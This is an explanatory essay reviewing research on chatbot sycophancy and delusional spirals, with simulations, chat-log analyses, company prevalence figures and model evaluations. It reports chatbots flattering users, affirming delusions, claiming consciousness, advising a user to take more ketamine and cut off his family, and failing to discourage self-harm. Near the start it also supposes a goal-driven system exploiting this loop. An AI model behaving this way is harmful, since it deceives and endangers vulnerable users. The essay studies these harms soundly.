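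Each supportive reply multiplies the odds a user gives to a view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Twelve more replies for the false view than against it would raise her confidence in it from 50% to over 99%. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The simulated users almost never became 99% sure of the false view with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that always flattered them. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, users became that sure significantly more often than with the impartial chatbot.

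Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which true evidence to present. Each round has two pieces of evidence, and each piece has a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way, so at least one does so 64% of the time. A user who keeps stating the false view would therefore hear true evidence for it in 64% of rounds, compared with 40% from an impartial chatbot. On average, she would move further from the truth.

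Warning users about sycophancy also helped, but didn't fully protect them. Under the p/t bound, a user who starts out 50% sure of a false view, and whose expectations about the chatbot are right on average, has at most about one chance in 99 of becoming 99% sure of it. The most vulnerable users in the simulations were "ideal" except that they trusted a biased source, which is the same mistake that let the prosecutor convict everyone.

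Real users may not make good use of a warning. Chandra and colleagues cite press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who used a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, who might have corrected him. His transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him, but his delusion kept growing.

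A system with a goal could use the same loop by affirming only the ideas that served that goal. There is no sign in any of these cases that a chatbot did this.

### Signs of the loop in chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI system labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. The chatbots attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were conscious in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages, though people who were already deeply involved may have both written more romantic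 messages and had longer conversations.

These were among the worst cases, since many of the users came from a support group and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. So the figures describe what happens when such conversations go wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the chatbots influenced the users or merely echoed them, by fitting a statistical model to what appear to be largely the same logs. In the model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and the effect fades with each turn. The model predicted the logs significantly better when it included an effect of the chatbot on the user.

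Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect halved in less than one turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and faded more slowly. On average, it raised the odds of a delusional message from the user by about 46%. For someone who would otherwise write such messages 5% of the time, the rate would rise to about 7%.

The largest effect was the chatbot's influence on itself, which on average roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. A model that has already called someone a prophet tends to keep making similar claims. If this is right, reducing flattery may not be enough, and a chatbot also needs to be able to contradict its earlier replies. Clearing the history, as the 19-year-old's clinicians arranged, might help for the same reason.

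Mehta and colleagues showed that the chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user wrote later, but this doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the delusions. Someone who sleeps less each night may become more delusional whatever the chatbot does, and the chatbot's earlier replies could predict this because they reflected an earlier stage of the same illness. The AI system that labelled the messages also made mistakes. According to human raters, about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not.

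### How often it happens

OpenAI and Anthropic have searched their own users' conversations for signs of such problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses a system that flags conversations matching descriptions of warning signs. Outside clinicians had reviewed these descriptions. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming, and a stronger one rated the rest.

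| Source | What the system looked for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users active in a week |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of users active in a week |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% of conversations |
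| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% of conversations |

ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so Platformer calculated that OpenAI's percentages amount to about 560,000 people (0.07%) with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. But these people may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for people who don't use it. The flagging system also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000.

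The 0.07% is a share of people and the 0.076% is a share of conversations, so their similarity is a coincidence. If every user had ten conversations a week and each severe case involved a different person, 0.076% of conversations would mean 0.76% of users each week.

Anthropic's "severe" category also includes conversations in which Claude simply made up information, not just those in which it confirmed a delusion, such as a government plot against the user. The ratings matched human ones to within one level more than 95% of the time, but with only four levels, a system could meet that standard while often confusing "moderate" with "severe". Such errors would matter a great deal because the severe category is so rare. But the researchers saw single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who acted on a false belief and never mentioned it. They think their figures for actual harm are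 probably too low.

In the moderate and severe cases, the distortion came mostly from Claude validating what users already believed, and it usually grew as the conversation went on. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion received a higher than average share of thumbs-up ratings. People in such conversations may therefore be among the least likely to report a problem.

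### Dependence

Users can become dependent on a chatbot without being deluded. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT in which heavy users were lonelier, more isolated and more emotionally dependent. The most isolated participants accounted for much of this pattern. Loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot heavily, so the association alone doesn't show that the chatbot made them worse.

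The effects can also be mixed for the same person. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research in which one group of companion chatbot users, the "satisfied dependents", were less lonely but also had more problematic use. Some users of Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion, felt intense loss when the company changed how the companion behaved. A company that can cause such a loss could influence its users through incentives, which the p/t bound doesn't cover.

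People who depend on a chatbot seem more likely to adopt distorted beliefs. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm more often when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Someone who relies on a chatbot this much is less likely to check its answers with anyone else.

Random assignment can help separate the effect of a chatbot from the loneliness that leads people to it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial that assigned people to either chat with Replika or do an activity without AI. Such a trial can measure effects on common problems like loneliness. But if fewer than one user in a thousand develops a delusion, a trial of a few hundred people would probably include no cases.

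### How newer models respond

OpenAI reports that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 improved its answers to people in distress. In a set of difficult mental health conversations, the company's automated test rated 92% of the new version's answers acceptable, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time across the mental health tests.

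Researchers outside the companies have found less consistent progress. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and had several models write the next reply in each. Another AI model judged whether the reply was delusional, for instance because it endorsed a false belief or claimed to be conscious. Models that were newer, larger or did more reasoning weren't reliably safer. GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 15.6% of the time, but the rate was 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

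A model failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% when researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history. Short tests may therefore miss the riskiest conversations.

These percentages don't measure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers chose histories in which a chatbot had already behaved badly. The newer model also had to continue from another model's replies. If it had written the replies from the start, it might have challenged the user's first strange idea, and the conversation might have gone differently.

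Simulated users, unlike a replayed history, can respond to what a model says. *SimAI* (2026) uses 42 simulated vulnerable users to test GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 over long conversations. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes earlier work in which models were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the simulated user only hinted at it. That is worrying because a delusion may be easiest to correct while the person is still unsure. But *SimAI* warns that such tests describe how models behave towards simulations. They can't show whether a real person would have become more deluded.

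### Would these people have become ill anyway?

The most serious objection to all this is that psychosis is common enough to coincide with chatbot use by chance. Suppose that one person in 5,000 has a first episode each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people a year. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusion linked to chatbots. Coincidence alone could produce far more, so the number of reports isn't evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

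Delusions have also long involved the technology of their time. In their study of chat logs, Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. Radio and television later appeared in delusions without necessarily causing them. A person who would once have believed the television was sending him messages may now believe ChatGPT is.

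All three patients had other risk factors. Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's illness. He also stopped taking his antipsychotic during his later hospital stay, after his care plan restricted his use of chatbots, so the chatbot's advice may not fully explain his first refusal. The 19-year-old was already psychotic, and he improved after his clinicians changed his medication and his chatbot use at the same time. A psychiatrist who wasn't involved in the woman's case told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

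But the objection is weaker against the claim that a chatbot can make an illness worse. Someone who would have become ill anyway might have held his delusions less firmly, or accepted treatment sooner, if the chatbot had disagreed with him. Unlike a television, a chatbot can answer questions about a person's delusion or tell him to skip his medication. Case reports make this harm plausible, though they can't show how much difference the chatbot made.

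Better evidence would come from comparing people who differ only in the chatbot they use. Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to give anyone a chatbot designed to encourage delusions. But a company could give a safer version to a random half of its users first and see whether fewer of them became ill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.07% to 0.056%, it would need about half a million people in each group. That is impractical for a university but a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. The company would have to measure illness through something like medical records, because a safer chatbot might change only what people tell it.

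Medical records with dated chat logs could also show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes plans to study patients' logs. To find out whether chatbots cause more people to become ill, researchers would also need logs from similar people who used chatbots heavily and stayed well.

### Limits that differ between people

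If chatbots do cause or worsen some of these delusions, an average effect could hide this, just as averages hide the strongest responses to hypnosis. If a month of conversation moved one person in a thousand by 90 points on a 100-point scale and nobody else, the average shift would be 0.09 points. An experiment with 5,000 participants would probably include about five such people and find no effect.

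People vulnerable to delusion may also be hard to identify in advance, because that vulnerability can change within days, whereas responsiveness to hypnosis changes little over decades. The man in Shah and Morrin's report had no psychiatric history and had used AI without trouble for years. After heavy drug use and then a week of almost no sleep, he was ready to believe that he had reached a new level of enlightenment, a claim he might have laughed at a month earlier.

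How far a chatbot can influence someone also depends on who else she talks to. If she mentions her theory at dinner, her family can question it, but if she has stopped seeing them, she may hear only the chatbot's view. Influence over months is therefore very different from influence in one sitting, which leaves little time for her relationships to change.

Nobody has shown, however, that a chatbot could use the loop to give a particular delusion to a person chosen at random.
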